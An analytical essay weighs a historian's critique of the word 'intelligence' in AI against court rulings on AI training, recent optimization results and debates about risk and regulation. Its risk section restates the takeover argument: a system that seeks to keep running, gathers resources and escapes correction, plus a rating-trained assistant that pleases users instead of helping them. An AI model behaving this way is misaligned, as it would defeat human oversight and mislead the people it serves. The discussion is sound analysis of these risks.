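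These two rulings make it hard to say that mind metaphors favour companies. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, says that AI companies often liken training to teaching people, but people on the authors' side made a version of the comparison in both cases. Anthropic benefited when Alsup accepted the metaphor, and Meta benefited on the first factor when Chhabria rejected it. Chhabria's wording also bears on Penn's point about vanishing quotation marks. He put them around "memory" and, at first, "trained", but wrote without them that language models "learn to understand language". He still distinguished models from human readers.

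The same is true of the Third Circuit's decision of September 2026, which Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for court opinions, and a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from opinions and labelled how well each passage answered it. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service.

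Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that ROSS's program "had to learn" what made a passage responsive, but gave ROSS no credit for it. ROSS had presented the case as being about the future of legal technology, but she called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a highly similar purpose. The ruling doesn't settle the larger disputes, since ROSS's system retrieved existing passages and did not generate new text.

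The case also complicates Penn's picture of enclosure, in which the worry is that technology companies will use AI to enclose the commons. Court opinions are free for anyone to copy, and ROSS had about ten million of them. Thomson Reuters owned a private asset built on this public material and used copyright to defend it against the start-up. The established publisher was closer to enclosing the commons than the AI company was.

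The largest of these disputes is still undecided. In April 2025, a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the two companies say their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them, while the publishers describe unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Stein has accepted fifty-six briefs from outside groups and individuals. OpenAI has cited twenty briefs in its support, including one from the US government, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The government's brief is some evidence for Penn's parallel about states and companies wanting the same things. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes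 to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that the two sides had finished their written arguments on fair use and that Stein had yet to schedule a hearing.

Penn was right that arguments about machine learning and human minds would move into the courts, and *Bartz* shows that a judge can find them persuasive. Penn's prediction that history would matter has been less accurate. The judges argued about readers, schoolchildren, competitors and book sales, and their decisions did not depend on whether AI's early theorists had borrowed from neurophysiology or from economics. A judge who agreed with all of "Animo nullius" would still have to decide whether the copying was transformative and whether it harmed the market for the originals.

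Penn could reply that the history has an indirect effect, by making it seem natural to say that a model learns. That may be so, but Alsup, Chhabria and Montgomery-Reeves all described machines as learning or being trained, and they reached quite different conclusions. If Stein rules for OpenAI and gives the models' "learning" as a main reason, Penn's account of the second step will have considerably more support.

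## What the critique means for debates about capability, risk and hype

Penn has also written about AI for newspapers, policymakers and the wider public. He sometimes argues that AI systems do less than their makers claim, and sometimes warns that they may soon do too much. Both can be true of different systems, but evidence that AI is becoming more capable strengthens his warning and weakens his claim that the systems are oversold.

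### From corporations to intentions

In his *Economist* essay *AI thinks like a corporation*, Penn (2018) reports Herbert Simon's view that AI was born in social science. To compare AI with corporations, Penn quotes the political scientist David Runciman, who calls corporations "another form of artificial thinking-machine" because people design them to take decisions for themselves. Runciman adds that many fears about intelligent robots are fears people have had about corporations for hundreds of years. Penn notes that nobody went to jail after the 2010 BP oil spill, which killed eleven people, and reports Runciman's worry that AI will offer similar ways to escape liability.

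AI lets institutions sort people into categories on a large scale, and Penn warns in the essay that careless labels do harm "when they assert false authority". The warning is about labels that a system attaches to people, such as "high risk" on a loan application. Penn makes a similar complaint about the word "intelligence" elsewhere, but not in this passage.

*Algorithmic Silence* (Penn, 2021) proposed keeping "highly abstract digital decision systems" out of some places where people make decisions. The name comes from music, in which composers write rests as well as notes. Penn's main example is American cities' bans on facial recognition. He argues that every automated system needs people to correct it, update it and work around its mistakes, so someone who has to deal with dozens of such systems has less time for anything else. A ban also puts the burden of proof on those who want to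 introduce the system. Penn's 2024 essay in *Time* discussed the related idea of limiting everyday exposure to AI.

Part of "Algorithmic Silence" depends on AI being weak. Penn calls "artificial intelligence" a "wishful mnemonic", a phrase an MIT engineer used in 1976 to complain about researchers who named programs after what they hoped the programs would do. A team at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto had described AI as a drop in the cost of prediction. Penn replied that it had merely become cheaper to "feign prediction", because most "predictive" systems find correlations in past events without identifying causes.

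This argument is weak. Penn supports it by quoting a claim that no paper had predicted a future result, but the claim comes from a survey of attempts to predict elections from Twitter posts. A system also doesn't need to identify a cause to make a prediction. Weather models that learn from past data make forecasts days ahead, and anyone can check those forecasts. Penn's better example is a program that supposedly "predicts" people's sexual orientation from photographs, which isn't forecasting anything.

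The proposal doesn't depend on the argument about prediction. Penn writes that a ban makes it "moot" whether such techniques work on the human face. A city might ban facial recognition because it makes too many mistakes, or because it is accurate enough for the police to track everyone.

The 2024 paper on the intention economy is mostly about systems that work. Companies in today's attention economy sell advertisers the chance to be noticed, while in an intention economy they would sell forecasts of what people are about to do and opportunities to change it. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) connects this with Simon's point that organisations must pass on only the information that is relevant.

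The University of Cambridge gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's complaint about overwork and offers to book a cinema ticket. An automated auction among advertisers could influence which suggestion the user hears. The same method could steer people towards a political candidate. Penn says that "unless regulated, the intention economy will treat your motivations as the new currency", but also that these developments are not necessarily bad.

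Chaudhary and Penn describe the intention economy as an "aspiration" of the industry, and much of their evidence is what companies say they want. In 2023, for example, OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention". They also cite Apple's App Intents, software that connects apps to Siri. An "intent" in Apple's software is an action that an app can perform, so the name is not evidence that Apple infers what users intend. Apple's documentation is better evidence, because it describes predicting what a user might do next.

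Penn's vocabulary has also changed. In their abstract, Chaudhary and Penn describe tools that "infer", "understand" and "forecast" human plans. "Infer" and "forecast" are ordinary statistical terms, but researchers in the early 1950s put words like "understand" in quotation marks. The inconsistency is small, since Penn objects in his history to treating AI as mainly a science of mind, and someone can avoid that while still using a few mental verbs. It suggests that these verbs are hard to avoid when a system does something useful with language.

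### How Penn differs from Bender, Cave and Haigh

The linguist Emily Bender puts more emphasis on salesmanship. Bender (2026) writes that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and calls the Dartmouth proposal a "pitch". The proposal presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", which she says avoided the need to support the idea or define its terms. She also thinks that scientists who talk about thinking machines benefit from their audiences' familiarity with science fiction.

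Penn agrees that the term has covered very different methods. In a historical review for the Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), he calls AI a "suitcase word" whose meaning depends on the decade. But he finds more continuity than Bender does, because AI has always relied on large-scale computing infrastructure and the people who run it. Bender's claim also fits the present less well than it fits 1956, since a single model can now write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

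The philosopher Stephen Cave criticises the concept of intelligence itself. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argues that people have long used claims about who is intelligent to justify the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the colonised. This objection would apply even if AI had grown entirely out of brain science. Penn sympathises with it, but his own argument about administration and economics doesn't depend on it.

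Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, studies "AI" as a brand. A brand can stay valuable without deceiving anyone, even if the products sold under it change completely. Penn's Royal Society review cites Haigh on another case of borrowed prestige, Google's "moonshot" projects, which cost a tiny fraction of what NASA spent to reach the Moon.

### Results that stand under any name

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). Both problems concern linear programming, which is finding the best plan when resources are limited, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make from the flour, sugar and oven time it has.

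The first result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In linear programming, the possible plans form a many-sided shape, and a classic method looks for the best plan by moving along the edges from corner to corner. The second result is the AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges always exists between any two corners. The proof checker Lean confirmed the disproof.

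Both results would be just as correct if everyone called the system a "complex information processor". Penn could point out that George Dantzig developed linear programming, a central tool of operations research, for US Air Force planning in the 1940s. That illustrates the history well, but it doesn't make the mathematics less impressive.

The results do count against some of Penn's remarks about ability. Penn and his co-authors called AI's products "pastiche", but no existing text contained these solutions. In the Royal Society review, Penn wrote that, on one view, AI is a loss leader that "need not live up to its hype" to make money. He supported this with complaints from 2023 that GPT-4's answers were getting worse, which are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The business claim may still hold, however good the products are.

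Penn also suggested in "Algorithmic Silence" that AI was unlikely to change the social order significantly. He meant mainly that the same people would keep their wealth and power, which a proof about polyhedra doesn't refute. But the forecast seemed more likely to hold when Penn thought many of these systems only appeared to predict.

### The risk argument without "intelligence"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set out at length a standard argument for catastrophic risk. It is roughly this: AI will become more intelligent than people, its goals may conflict with theirs, and the more intelligent side will win. To test whether the argument fails if "intelligence" is a misleading word, one can restate it using only capabilities and goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change, so even a thermostat has one.

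1. Developers will build systems that plan and act more effectively than the people supervising them, in areas such as programming, persuasion and running organisations.
2. Developers choose systems by how they behave in training. A system may therefore end up with a goal that produced good behaviour there but leads to something else in the world.
3. For most goals, a system will achieve more if it keeps running and controls more money, computers and access.
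4. A sufficiently capable system could get these things against its supervisors' wishes and prevent them from correcting it.
5. People could therefore permanently lose control to a system whose goal they do not share.

The critique leaves steps 2 and 3 almost unchanged, because they aren't really about intelligence. An example for step 2 is a customer-service system that its developers train to get high ratings. It might learn to please customers instead of solving their problems, and the two would look alike until a customer needed to hear bad news.

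Runciman's corporations illustrate step 3 well. A corporation has no mind, yet it usually seeks revenue, resists closure and lobbies against rules that would limit it. The comparison gives some reason for optimism, since people have lived with corporations for centuries. But a corporation needs employees, who can refuse orders or report a crime, and an AI system that needed no employees would lack that check.

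Steps 1 and 4 need more evidence if the argument doesn't use the word "intelligence". If intelligence is a single quantity, a system that solves famous problems in mathematics must have a lot of it, and so should also be good at persuading people and evading control. Without that assumption, each ability needs its own evidence, and the optimization results, though excellent evidence of mathematical ability, are weak evidence of an ability to persuade.

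A defender of the argument can reply that the abilities have improved together, because developers train one model on many kinds of material and it gets better at many kinds of task. This reply is reasonable, and it makes generality something researchers can measure, whereas the original wording more or less assumed it.

Some of the evidence comes from Penn's side of the debate. Chaudhary points to CICERO, a Meta AI agent that reportedly plays Diplomacy at a human level. The game requires players to infer one another's intentions and to persuade. So Chaudhary and Penn are warning about one of the abilities that step 1 requires. The danger they describe, the intention economy, involves a system that does what its owner wants, whereas the system in step 4 acts against its owner.

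Penn is sceptical of such arguments mostly because he thinks they misdirect attention. In "Algorithmic Silence" he borrows the term "wishful worries" for problems that people would be lucky to have, because their real ones are worse. He also thinks that characters like the Terminator make people look for a dangerous individual when the harm comes from many systems at once. He prefers the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods.

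The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the same tale in 1960 to make an argument close to the restated one. He warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Penn's flood consists of countless small demands on people's time, while Wiener's comes from one machine that nobody can stop. Neither rules out the other, and Penn doesn't show that any of the five steps is false.

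Cave's criticism applies more directly to step 4. He argues that the old association between intelligence and dominance encourages fears of superintelligence, since people who think the clever are entitled to rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. This may well explain some of the fear, but anyone who still finds the restated version convincing has another reason to fear superintelligence.

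### What another description can change

The choice of words can affect whom people hold responsible. If a letter says "the AI rejected your claim", the claimant has nobody to complain to. It could instead say "the council bought a program that rejects claims like yours, and no employee checked the result", which identifies a buyer, a supplier and a decision to save on staff. Penn cites a 2018 estimate that software bugs killed more than a thousand patients a year in the United Kingdom, with doctors or nurses often taking the blame. A better description would make the software and the people who bought it harder to overlook, though it wouldn't settle who was legally liable.

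The word "intelligence" can also affect which harms get attention, because someone who thinks of a product as a mind is unlikely to ask how many people work on it. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, helped start the recent boom in AI. Its creators estimated that students would need nineteen years to label the pictures, and instead hired 49,000 people in 167 countries through an online platform, who finished in two and a half years. Penn also reports that Facebook had twelve content moderators for 120 million users in 2009 and between 15,000 and 20,000 for about 2.25 billion in 2019. The ratio rose from one moderator for every ten million users to at least one for every 150,000, during a decade in which the company increasingly promoted its AI. Better systems may since have reduced the need for moderators.

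The main danger for buyers is assuming a system that does one thing well will do related things well. Penn compares a driverless car in Phoenix, which has dry weather and a regular grid of streets, with the same car in the wet, twisting lanes of Aberdeen. A buyer in Aberdeen who thinks of the car as an intelligent driver may expect it to cope, as a person from Phoenix probably would. The same buyer would ask for a test in Aberdeen if they thought of the car as a system that had passed one in Phoenix.

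Lawmakers can make a similar mistake. When members of the US Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about harmful content on Facebook, he repeatedly said that artificial intelligence would help solve the problem. According to Penn, nobody had yet tested whether it could. In the Royal Society review, Penn endorses a proposal by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale to make firms show that their AI is secure, accurate and non-discriminatory before they deploy it. This rule would work equally well whatever the technology was called, because firms would have to provide evidence about the system itself.

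The review also cites the researcher Seda Gürses, who warns of "predatory infrastructure". She thinks large companies use talk of AI's exceptional nature to draw universities and other organisations into pay-as-you-go software such as Microsoft 365. If so, a university could end up dependent on a supplier because of a product it hardly uses. Universities therefore have reason to examine the contract as well as the demonstration, even when the AI is very good.

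The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* applies Simon and Newell's old name, "complex information processing", to present AI models. It groups them with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to manageable summaries. This description prompts useful questions about what the summaries leave out and who controls them. But AI models can write proofs on request, which no market or bureaucracy has done, so a lawmaker who relied on the comparison might underestimate what the models can do.

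### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) reports in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, without changing the legal definition. The example is not Penn's, but it is useful because the name changed on a known date while the systems stayed the same.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for something that far exceeds human ability in almost every area. Federal law defines AI much more broadly. Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, it is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends which tax returns to audit could meet this definition, and an agency following the order would have to call it Super Intelligence.

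If Penn is right about prestige, officials may hesitate more to overrule a program called "the Super Intelligence" than the same program, with the same mistakes, called "the model". But the grander name might make them suspicious, or they might stop noticing it within a month. Researchers could test this by comparing how often officials overruled the same programs before and after the order.

The order fits less well with the idea that flattering names hide the interests behind them. The administration ordered the change of vocabulary publicly, so its role is visible and anyone can ask what it hopes to gain. The name also hasn't kept officials from asking for safeguards. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December under the White House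 Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the same day as the order.

The government's new vocabulary most clearly hinders debates about risk. Before the order, a member of Congress could propose a ban on superintelligence and expect colleagues to understand that it wouldn't apply to spam filters. Now the same words could cover both, so a carefully written bill would have to specify which capabilities it covered.
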